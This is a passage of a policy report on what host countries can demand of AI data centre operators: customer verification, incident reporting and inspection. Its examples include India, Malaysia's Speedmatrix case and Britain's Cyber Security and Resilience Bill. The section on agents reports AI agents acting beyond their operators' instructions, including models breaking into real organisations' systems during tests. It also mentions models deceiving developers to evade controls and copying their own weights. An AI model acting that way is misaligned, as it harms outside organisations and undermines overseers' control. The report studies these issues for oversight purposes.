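Corvane can also rent 10,000 chips from a reseller that already rents them from the British provider. The provider checks the reseller, finds nothing wrong with its owners and approves the order. Corvane owns no part of the reseller, so adding up accounts by owner would not lead to Corvane.

To close this gap, Maravia would have to make resellers verify their own customers and give the regulator the names of the large ones. If a reseller is abroad, Maravia may have no practical way to punish it, but could instead forbid the British provider to supply any reseller that does not accept these duties by contract. The American proposal took this approach, which works because the provider can cut off the reseller's access to chips. There may be several resellers in a chain, so each contract has to require the next company to accept the same duties.

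### India's customer records

India's cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), issued directions on 28 April 2022. They apply to data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address by sending traffic through their own servers. These businesses must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, its "ownership pattern", its "purpose for hiring services", the dates of the rental and the internet addresses it uses.

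CERT-In said the directions cover companies that serve users in India even if they have no office there. It gave providers until 25 September 2022 to start validating customers' details.

| | US proposal, 2024 | Indian directions, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers | Foreign ones | All |
| Minimum size of order | None | None |
| Owners | Anyone with at least 25% or substantial control | "Ownership pattern", with no percentage |
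| How long the provider keeps records | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it | Five years after the customer leaves |
| If verification fails | Provider must have a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing the account | No express rule |
| Status in December 2026 | Apparently not finalised | In force |

The Indian duty is broad but vague. A provider could list a customer's immediate shareholders and argue that it had recorded the ownership pattern, without identifying the people who ultimately own the customer. Providers also don't have to total a customer's compute or report large orders to the government. CERT-In can demand information when it investigates an incident, so the records are more useful for explaining incidents than for preventing them.

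ExpressVPN responded by removing its servers from India in June 2022. NordVPN and Surfshark did the same that month, and Proton VPN followed in September. The VPN companies continued to offer Indian internet addresses through servers in other countries.

This is weak evidence of how AI data centre operators would respond. VPN companies sell anonymity, so the rule threatened their whole business, and they could replace a few rented servers cheaply. A large cloud provider already knows who its paying customers are and cannot move a data centre in a month. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all announced large new investments in India since the directions took effect.

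There is little evidence of enforcement. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported that Apple and Google had removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after an order from the Home Ministry. This let the government act against providers abroad through companies within its reach. CERT-In does not appear to have publicly penalised a data centre or cloud provider for poor customer records. Offenders can face up to a year in prison, and in 2023 India raised the maximum fine from 100,000 rupees to 10 million rupees (a little over $100,000). But without known cases or published inspections, it is hard to tell whether the records are reliable.

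### Malaysia and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out AI chips, started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space in data centres and brought its own servers. In November 2026 it faced two allegations that are easy to confuse.

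AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reported that Speedmatrix may have helped to deliver restricted American chips to China. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that those chips were in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, belonging to the Malaysian company YTL.

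Malaysian law covered the first situation, because companies have needed a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips since July 2025. But if the chips stayed in Johor and Alibaba used them over the internet, nobody exported anything from Malaysia. Importing the chips required no permit either, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that even American export controls did not generally cover remote use before the November rule.

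On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Megaspeed said the same day that it took American export law extremely seriously and welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

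The government's position changed within a day. On 13 November the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. The Star's *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari* (2026) reported that Johari also offered to help with any formal request for an investigation. The ministry denied that it had ever cleared either company. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry described those visits as routine monitoring.

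The ministry also said that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies to take them into account. Later that month, the United States added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its Entity List, which bars them from buying AI chips and other sensitive technology without an American licence. On 24 November, Tan reported that Malaysia's investment agency would advise all data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The ministry repeated the warning on 30 November and called on Nvidia to be open about its dealings with Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026).

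The advice did not have the force of a licence condition, but at least one operator acted. DayOne, a Singapore-based company that leased 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, told its lenders it was ending the contract, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). DayOne hopes to list its shares in the United States and began contacting lenders shortly after the American announcement, so the American decision probably influenced it more than Malaysia's advice did.

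An 18-megawatt lease is large enough to matter for customer verification. If each B200 chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a tenant could run about 9,000 chips. At 16-bit precision, those chips would complete 10^26 operations in less than five months.

In response to the affair, Johari has raised the possibility of a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. He said companies planning to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they were bringing in. This would give Malaysia a register of chips, but it might not cover existing sites or tenants that bring their own servers. Even if it did, the register would only show that Speedmatrix had the chips. To find out whether Alibaba was using them, Malaysia would also have to make Speedmatrix identify its own customers.

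## What incidents can a host require operators to report?

A host can require operators to report outages and break-ins, as the European Union, Australia and India already do. Britain is close to extending its own rules to data centres. These laws cover the theft of model weights fairly well, but they mostly don't cover attacks that a tenant launches from rented machines, or AI systems that act outside their instructions.

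### The parts of a reporting duty

Suppose engineers at the British cloud provider in Maravia discover that somebody has broken into their network. Whether they have to tell the government depends first on what the law counts as an incident. A narrow definition covers only events that interrupt the service. A wider one also covers unauthorised access to data, and some laws include near misses, which could have caused serious harm but didn't.

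The law must also specify who reports. If it names only the facility operator, the Singaporean company has to report an intrusion into its cooling controls, but the British company does not have to report one into its servers. The report usually goes to a cybersecurity agency, a regulator or both.

The deadline for reporting an incident normally runs from when the company becomes aware of it, which may be months after the intruder got in. Companies and regulators can disagree about whether an unexplained alarm counts as awareness. India's directions make such disputes less likely because the deadline can also run from when someone else tells the company about the incident.

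| Law | First report | Later reports | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report within a month of the 72-hour one | National cyber response team or regulator |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | 12 hours if the incident materially disrupts essential goods or services, 72 hours for others that affect the site | A written version within 84 or 48 hours, if the first report was by phone | Australian Signals Directorate |
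| India: CERT-In directions | 6 hours | Further details within a reasonable time | CERT-In |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 24 hours | 72 hours | Ofcom for data centres and the Information Commission for cloud providers, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |

The Indian rule would give the provider until 3 p.m. on Monday. The Australian rule would give it until 9 p.m. that day if the intruder had disrupted an essential service, and until Thursday morning otherwise. The EU and British rules would require a short notice by Tuesday morning and a fuller one by Thursday morning.

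A six-hour deadline brings help sooner, but the engineers may know almost nothing by then. The EU's two-stage reporting is a sensible compromise because the first notice covers little more than whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.

How the government handles a report also affects whether companies send one. Under NIS2, the authority should reply within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice if the company asks for it. Reporting an incident also does not in itself increase a company's liability under the directive. Without that protection, a company with weak security would have a reason to decide that nothing reportable had happened.

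### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in 2024 but still sets no minimum requirements for their cybersecurity or resilience, according to the UK Government's *Data centres*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that by bringing them under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already cover services such as energy and drinking water.

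The Bill covers data centres with a *rated IT load* of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner. Rated IT load is the power supplied to the installed computers in normal operation. A developer that trained models in its own 100-megawatt building would therefore have to report incidents in Britain. The same building would fall outside Singapore's foundational licence, and NIS2 does not treat an in-house site as a data centre service.

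Operators would have three months after designation to give Ofcom, the communications regulator, their names, addresses, contact details and directors' names. They would have to report changes within seven days. The resulting register would not list tenants. Most other essential services have no equivalent duty to supply these details. Ben Spencer, the opposition's technology spokesman, told MPs that the duty reflected how little the government knew about the data centre sector, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) records.

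#### What counts as an incident

The 2018 regulations require operators to report an incident only when it has significantly affected the continuity of a service. For data centres, the Bill would extend this to incidents that have, or *could have had*, a significant impact on the operator's systems, on the continuity of its service or on Britain more generally. An operator could then have to report an intruder who reached the cooling controls and left without touching anything.

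Cloud providers have a narrower duty to report. Under the Bill as introduced in November 2025, they must report an incident only if it has already affected the operation or security of their systems and has had, or is likely to have, a significant impact in the United Kingdom. The data centre operator, which runs the building, must therefore report near misses, but the cloud provider, which runs the servers, need not. This makes sense for power failures, but for AI incidents it gives the broader duty to the data centre operator, which sees less of what happened than the cloud provider does.

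The wide wording could also produce many trivial reports. The trade association techUK pointed out that "technically any phishing email" is capable of having a significant impact on a badly defended company. According to Hansard, Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the Bill through the Commons committee, replied that unsuccessful phishing emails would clearly not count and that later regulations would set thresholds for each sector. Some peers still wanted narrower wording, and in August Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting "could have had" from the data centre definition, as listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

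#### Customers and penalties

After sending the full report, a data centre operator or cloud provider would have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them about it. The law firm TLT's guide, *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, describes this as a duty to inform UK customers. A Japanese tenant with no British presence might therefore have to rely on its contract to learn of a break-in.

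The Bill as introduced sets a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the more serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for others. Ofcom could also impose daily fines while a breach continued. Singapore counts only local turnover when calculating fines.

The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the Bill passes, the reporting duties won't take effect until further regulations are made.

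### Stolen weights

Suppose the intruder in Maravia copied the Japanese tenant's model weights and left every machine running. Britain's current regulations would not require a report, because the service never stopped. Narayan told MPs that this "cannot be right", giving a similar example of criminals who copy confidential data without disrupting anything.

The Bill would only partly solve this problem. In judging whether an incident's impact was significant, a cloud provider would have to consider whether the confidentiality of users' data had been compromised. But it would also consider how many users were affected and over what area, and only impact in the United Kingdom would count. If an intruder stole one Japanese customer's data from a British data centre, the provider could argue that the harm was in Japan. The later regulations could close this gap by treating any theft of model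 weights from a British site as significant.

The EU's rule is clearer. A 2024 regulation that spells out NIS2's requirements for cloud and data centre providers treats an incident as significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data related to the service, however many customers it affects. A data centre provider must also report if somebody compromises physical access to the site, so it would have to report a thief who walked in and removed a drive.

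India's list of reportable incidents includes data breaches and unauthorised access to systems or data. Australia's 72-hour reporting rule also covers breaches of confidentiality. But the Australian law applies to a data centre only if it stores or processes data for government or for another critical infrastructure business, so a site that served only foreign AI developers could fall outside it.

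Detecting incidents is a bigger problem than defining them. If a thief uses a tenant's stolen password, the provider may see only an authorised user downloading a large file. The tenant is more likely to notice the theft, but none of these laws requires an AI developer to report incidents simply because it rents computers in the country.

### An attack from rented machines

Suppose a tenant in Maravia rents servers in the ordinary way and uses them to break into the computer systems of a hospital group in Brazil. Nobody has broken into anything at the port, and all the machines there work as they should.

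Under the EU and Australian laws, the provider would probably have nothing to report, because both cover incidents affecting its own service or site. The test in the British Bill concerns both the provider's systems and harm in Britain. India's list is vaguer and includes "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting cloud systems. CERT-In could argue that this covers a customer's attack, and the provider could reply that the attack affected only the hospital's systems.

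Maravia might therefore hear about the attack from Brazil, after Brazilian investigators had traced it to the port, if governments are willing to share what they know. The British Bill would let the NCSC warn foreign authorities about some incidents, but according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government plans to limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would leave out Brazil.

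Banking has a better model for this case. American banks must report transactions they suspect are criminal, normally within 30 days of detecting them, even when the bank has suffered no harm. The model's weakness is the number of reports it generates. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

Maravia could reduce the number of reports by choosing a more definite trigger. It could require providers to report whenever they suspend a customer for a suspected cyberattack or receive a credible complaint from a foreign authority about such an attack. Providers already keep records of both. But a provider that never looked for misuse would have little to report, so the duty would work better alongside customer verification.

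Even a careful cloud provider will miss some attacks, because the attacker may be its customer's customer. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state, and had found it by monitoring how people used the model. A company renting chips to Anthropic would have seen only a large customer running its model as usual.

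### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task by itself, often over several hours. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about several cases that summer in which agents took "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported such incidents. In four of Anthropic's cases, its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

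The reporting laws define incidents mainly by what happened to the systems, so they treat an intrusion by an agent much like one by a human. If an agent at the port broke out of its own machines and took over another tenant's, the cloud provider would probably have to report the intrusion. An outside organisation that the agent broke into might also have to report it, if that organisation ran an essential service.

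If the agent did its damage elsewhere, the provider at the port would have no incident of its own, as in the Brazilian example. But here the tenant may not have intended any harm and may not know about it, at least until it reads the agent's logs.

It is also unclear whether the British Bill covers the companies that make these agents. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether a "relevant digital service" includes large language models and chatbots. In October, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was considering how near misses involving AI could be identified and reported. The government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents a week later.

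### What AI developers must report

Two American states instead put the duty to report incidents on the developer. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws concern frontier models, and SB 53 sets the 10^26-operation threshold.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | All frontier developers, though only those with annual revenue above $500 million risk a fine | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
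| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's deadline for reporting an incident is normally 15 days, but it is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is slow for a stolen password or a runaway agent, because either could cause much more damage in that time.

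The definitions are also narrower than a host might expect. California requires developers to report stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if death or bodily injury results. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only incident they must report even if no harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York amended its act to follow these definitions closely.

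The theft in Maravia would therefore probably not be reportable in either state unless somebody was hurt. Anthropic's four break-ins would probably not have been reportable either, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic disclosed them anyway, but a host cannot count on every developer to do the same.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what a host needs. Developers that sign it agree to send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured. Such breaches include theft of a model's weights and the model copying them out itself. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

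#### Why the facility operator may never find out

All these reports go to authorities in California, New York or Brussels. Nobody has to send a copy to the country where the model was running or to the company that runs the data centre.

The facility operator is unlikely to discover by itself that a tenant's model has caused an incident. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network may use no more electricity than one that books flights. The evidence is in the developer's logs, which the developer has good commercial reasons to keep private. Gowling WLG notes that the British Bill's requirements focus on the operator's own networks and systems, so the operator would have no general duty to investigate what its tenants' models were doing.

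Sometimes the developer won't immediately know where the incident happened either. Copies of a popular model run in many data centres, and the developer's software sends each request to whichever has room. The developer may have to search its records to find out whether a particular agent was running in Maravia or Ireland.

Maravia could require each company to report the incidents it can see. The facility operator would report physical intrusions and attacks on power or cooling, the cloud provider would report break-ins and account suspensions, and the tenant would report thefts of model weights and harm caused by agents. If the tenant had no office in Maravia, the provider's contract with it could require these reports, just as a contract can require a reseller to check its customers.

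Maravia could also ask developers for a copy of any incident report they sent to another government about a model that had been running in Maravia. This would add very little work for developers because they would already have written the report. The reports would miss any incident that the foreign definitions leave out, so Maravia would still need its own rule for stolen weights.

### Reporting the same incident several times

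Companies complain that they already have to report the same incident to too many authorities. A British data centre might have to notify Ofcom and the NCSC under the Bill, and the data protection regulator if personal data leaked. Telecoms law or its contracts with financial customers might require it to notify others too. The industry body UK Finance told MPs that extra reporting risked duplicating work without improving resilience. Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, argued that duplicate reports take staff away from the incident itself and can make the information worse.

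The complaint is fair, particularly in the first 24 hours, when the people who understand the incident are busy trying to stop it. The usual answer is a single reporting point, where a company files once and the government passes the report to every authority that needs it. British opposition MPs proposed requiring the government to publish plans for one within a year of the Bill becoming law. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP who had worked on a shared service for regulators of AI in health care, warned that a year was very tight. She said her service was still "ironing out all the glitches" after three years.

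The Bill has companies send their incident reports to the regulator and the NCSC at the same time. The European Commission went further in November 2025 and proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reports under NIS2, data protection law and several other EU laws.

A shared website doesn't remove the duplication if each law still has its own deadline and definition of an incident. The company then has to fill in one very long form or return to the website several times. A central store of reports is also an attractive target for attackers, because it describes weaknesses that companies may not have fixed yet. Maravia has an advantage because it has few reporting laws so far, and could give them all the same definitions and deadlines before it builds the website.

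Even with a national reporting point, an operator may also have to report to other countries. The British provider at the port might have to notify Maravia, Britain and any other country whose residents' data had leaked. Financial regulators have started to address this through the Financial Stability Board, an international body that published a common format for incident reports in 2025. Each country can still choose its own deadlines and which parts of the format to use, but a bank can send much the same information to all of them. If Maravia adopted a format that other hosts already used, a foreign operator would find it harder to argue that the duty was too expensive.

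## What can inspectors demand to see?

An incident report contains only what a company noticed and chose to write down. To check it, a host country has to send inspectors, and it needs a law or contract that sets out what they may see. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters without much help, but they need the cooperation of the tenant or, in some cases, the cloud provider to find out what an encrypted workload is doing.

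| Type of access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the building | Whether the declared chips are there and the locks and guards are adequate | Who uses the chips, or for what |
| Records | Who signed the contracts and how much compute each customer bought | Whether the records are complete, or who is behind a reseller |
| Live technical data | How hard the chips are working and, often, whether they are training a large model | What the model is for |
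| The workloads | Which code is running and on what data | What the same developer is doing at other sites |

### Entry to the building

Suppose the companies at Maravia's port declare 40,000 B200 chips, but somebody has secretly shipped 400 of them abroad. Instead of checking every chip, an inspector can pick 300 serial numbers at random from the inventory and ask to see those chips. One chip in 100 is missing, so the probability that all 300 are present is about 0.99^300, or 5%, which gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 40 chips were missing, she would need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

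An inspector should choose which serial numbers to check on the day of the visit, so that nobody can prepare. Labels can be swapped, but recent Nvidia data centre chips also contain a unique cryptographic key, which software can use to confirm a chip's identity.

A count like this would have helped Malaysia investigate the allegation that Speedmatrix had re-exported chips to China. It would not have helped with the other allegation, that Alibaba was using chips in Johor over the internet, because remote use doesn't move the chips.

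Sampling from the company's own list also cannot reveal chips that the company left off it. To look for those, the inspector can walk through the halls and read the meters. At about 2 kilowatts each, 40,000 chips need up to 80 megawatts. If the meter for the computing equipment shows 94 megawatts, something else is using 14 megawatts, which is enough for 7,000 more chips. The explanation may be innocent, such as a room of older servers, but the inspector now knows to ask about it. A low reading is much weaker evidence that no chips are missing from the list, because idle chips use far less power than busy ones.

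Some rooms may be off limits to the inspector, because another state's law applies in any part of the site that Maravia has agreed to treat as a data embassy.

### Records

The most useful records are customer files, chip inventories, power bills and network logs. Inspectors learn more by comparing records from different companies than by reading one company's files. An operator could forge its customer list but would struggle to make the forgery match the grid company's bills and the customs declarations for the chips.

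Network logs show which machines exchanged data and how much, even when the traffic is encrypted, so inspectors could use them to detect a split order like Corvane's.

Records don't help if the company never had the information, for example because its customer is a reseller. If the files are in London, out of the inspector's reach, Maravia could require the local subsidiary to produce them within a fixed time. India's 2022 directions take this approach to system logs, which companies must keep for 180 days. CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, later accepted that companies could store the logs abroad if they handed them over within a reasonable time.

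### Live technical data

Live data includes how much power each server rack is drawing, how busy the chips are and how much traffic passes between them. Inspectors could take readings during a visit or receive them continuously.

Power readings often show whether a tenant is training a large model. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 model. A public chatbot's power use instead follows a daily cycle that peaks when its customers are awake.

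A tenant that wanted to hide a training run could smooth out the swings in power use with batteries or pointless calculations. Honest tenants can also be hard to classify. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many tasks and rewarding its successes. While the model is producing those attempts, the chips behave much as they do when serving customers. Live data is therefore better for deciding which tenant to question than for proving a breach.

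### The workloads

Inspectors can answer some questions only by examining the workload (the code, data and model). These include whether a tenant is building a cyberattack tool and whether it ran a safety test it had promised.

In an ordinary cloud rental, the machines decrypt the tenant's data to process it. The provider's engineers could technically access that data, although the contract probably forbids it. An inspector with the right legal order might therefore need only the provider's cooperation to see the data.

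*Confidential computing* removes that option. The chip keeps the workload encrypted even in its memory. Before sending anything sensitive, the tenant asks the chip for an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. If the software matches what the tenant expected, the tenant sends the decryption key straight to the protected part of the machine. The provider never has the key, so a Maravian order against the provider would produce only encrypted data.

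An inspector could also use attestation. The chip could confirm that the tenant was running a program she had already examined and approved, without showing her the tenant's data. She would have to trust the chip's designer, and the method gives no information about chips the tenant has not declared.

#### Checking a job without reading it

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for treaties between rival states, which would want to check each other's AI development without giving away secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cautiously assumes that every party is willing and able to cheat. It concludes that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative advances in technology.

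Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with such agreements. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But the researchers warned that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to break them.

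One proposed method, similar to a financial audit, tests whether a tenant has described a computing job truthfully. While the job runs, a monitoring device records a digital fingerprint of the data passing between the chips, a short string that changes if any of the data changes. The inspector later picks a few moments at random, and the tenant repeats those parts of the job on a small, isolated group of machines that both sides have examined. If the fingerprints match, the tenant's description is probably true. The inspector learns whether they match but never takes away the model or the data.

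Fingerprints are hard to match because chips' rounding can make two runs of the same job differ slightly, and even a tiny difference changes the fingerprint. The device must also capture all the relevant traffic, or the tenant could run a second job unseen.

A host country has an easier task than a rival state because it can enter the building and fine the companies. But it still can't add these tools to a tenant's machines without the tenant noticing and probably objecting, so it would do better to require them before the tenant moves in.

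A government can also approach the developer directly. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers have been enforceable since August 2026 and apply to developers that sell in the EU, wherever their computers are. A small host like Maravia has less leverage, because a developer could leave its market at little cost. Some trade agreements also restrict demands for source code.

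### Inspection under the EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2 gives regulators their strongest powers over "essential entities". A data centre or cloud company usually counts as one if it has at least 250 employees, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. These figures normally include linked companies, so a small local subsidiary of a large foreign company can qualify.

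Regulators can inspect an essential entity's premises, make random checks, scan its systems for weaknesses and demand documents and data. They can also order regular security audits, or a special one after a serious incident. The company normally pays for targeted audits by an independent auditor. Regulators treat medium-sized companies more lightly, acting only when they have some evidence of a breach.

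If an essential entity ignores an order, the regulator can set a final deadline. If the company misses it, the regulator can temporarily suspend its certificate or authorisation for the service, or ask the responsible body or court to do so. It can also ask for the chief executive to be temporarily banned from managing the company. Both measures end when the company fixes the problem. But a country that doesn't license data centres has no authorisation to suspend, and losing a security certificate would not by itself stop a site from operating.

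All these powers are for checking cybersecurity. An inspector could ask how a provider prevents the theft of model weights, but would find it much harder to justify asking what a tenant was training.

#### When the supervisor is in another country

Most companies under NIS2 answer to the country where they are established, but data centre and cloud providers answer to the country of their *main establishment* in the EU, even if their machines are elsewhere. This is the country where the company mostly makes its decisions on managing cybersecurity risk. If it makes them outside the EU, as an American company may, its main establishment is in the EU country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations. If that country can't be determined, it is the EU country where the company has the most employees. A provider with no EU establishment must appoint a representative in one of the member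 states it serves, and answers to that state.

At Sines, Portugal would supervise Start Campus, assuming the company makes its security decisions in Portugal. If Microsoft's main establishment were in Ireland, Irish regulators would supervise its cloud service, even though the chips are in Portugal. Portugal could ask Ireland to investigate, and Ireland could ask Portugal to inspect the site. Portugal could then act against Microsoft under NIS2 only within the limits of Ireland's request. Either country could refuse a request only on certain grounds, for example if the work would be disproportionate or would harm its national security.

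The rule spares a company from having up to 27 supervisors with different demands. But the responsible country may have too few staff, or little interest in a building hundreds of kilometres away. Data protection law has a similar arrangement. Many American technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, and other European regulators complained for years that Ireland was slow to act against them. Portugal still has its other powers over the site, including planning law and measures to protect national security.

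In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 that would simplify the jurisdiction rules and give the EU's cybersecurity agency a larger role in coordinating supervision of cross-border companies. The amendments had apparently not become law by early December. Better coordination would help Portugal get an answer from Ireland sooner, but it wouldn't give Portugal the right to inspect on its own initiative.

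### Britain's clause on AI incidents

Under the 2018 network security regulations, British inspectors can already enter regulated companies' premises at reasonable times, examine equipment and copy documents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend that system to data centres. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled a new clause on AI.

According to Telecompaper, the clause would help the government find out how AI-related cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much wider power, under which ministers would be largely free to decide when to inspect an AI company, test its systems or order it to run tests itself, and could penalise companies that refused. The two accounts are compatible, because investigators could not explain why an agent broke into a network without seeing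 its logs and probably testing the model, and a power that allows this can easily be used for more.

#### Reach over foreign companies

Smith argued that the clause could apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the Bill could cover the model's developer as a "critical supplier". Regulators can give that status to a company whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service.

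This route depends on who uses the model, so it does not suit a host country well. A Japanese developer that rented servers in Britain would be the data centre's customer, not its supplier. It might fall outside the clause unless an essential service in Britain used its model. The clause could cover an American developer with no computers in Britain if a British power company relied on its software. Even then, British inspectors could not enter the developer's office in California without American consent.

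In an earlier set of amendments, the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, ministers proposed a power to direct certain companies to stop using, remove or modify a supplier's products if those products created a national security risk. The power would apply whether or not the supplier was established in Britain. An order to the company using the technology is easier to enforce than one to a foreign supplier, because the user has premises and bank accounts that British authorities can reach.

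#### The arguments over the clause

A week before the government tabled the clause, Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, but it has needed developers' agreement to test their models. As a reason for urgency, Narayan reported in his September statement that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

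Smith objected mainly to the timing. The government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. The government's factsheet is dated 3 November, eight days later.

Her complaint is reasonable for a power this broad, particularly since the Bill had been in development for more than five years (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The idea of inspecting AI companies was not entirely new to Parliament, though. The earlier amendment list refers to a clause Lord Clement-Jones had already proposed on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the AI Security Institute.

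Smith also warned that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Those figures suggest that a country can lose some access by regulating, but they don't show how much delay an inspection after an incident would cause.

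Other critics wanted Parliament to go further. A House of Lords committee urged ministers to widen cybersecurity regulation and make sure regulators had enough resources to enforce it, Martin reported. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims as gaps in British law. The report came out a month after the government tabled its clause, while the Bill was still before Parliament.

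The Bill still has to go back to the Lords. Even if the clause becomes law, British inspectors are unlikely to use it soon because, according to Telecompaper, the government plans to consult industry and make further regulations.

### Secrets, tenants and spies

Operators have good reasons to dislike inspections. A photograph of a server hall can reveal how a company arranges and cools its chips. Power readings can show a rival when a developer started a big training run. The site may also hold data from customers who have done nothing wrong, such as a hospital's patient records, which the cloud provider has promised to keep private.

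An inspector may also leak what she sees or spy for her government. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. A developer whose model weights are worth billions has to consider that Maravia might use inspections the same way, or that another state might do so by bribing a Maravian inspector.

Hosts often offer to use inspectors with security clearance. Britain did this with the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei. From 2010, staff with British clearance examined Huawei's products and source code at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury. This protected the code reasonably well, but in 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. One difficulty was confirming that the code the staff had examined matched the software in the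 equipment on British networks. An inspector who reads a tenant's training code has the same difficulty, unless something like attestation confirms that the machines are running that code.

Clearance also reassures the host more than the operator. It shows that Maravia trusts the inspector, but the operator fears that she will be loyal to Maravia.

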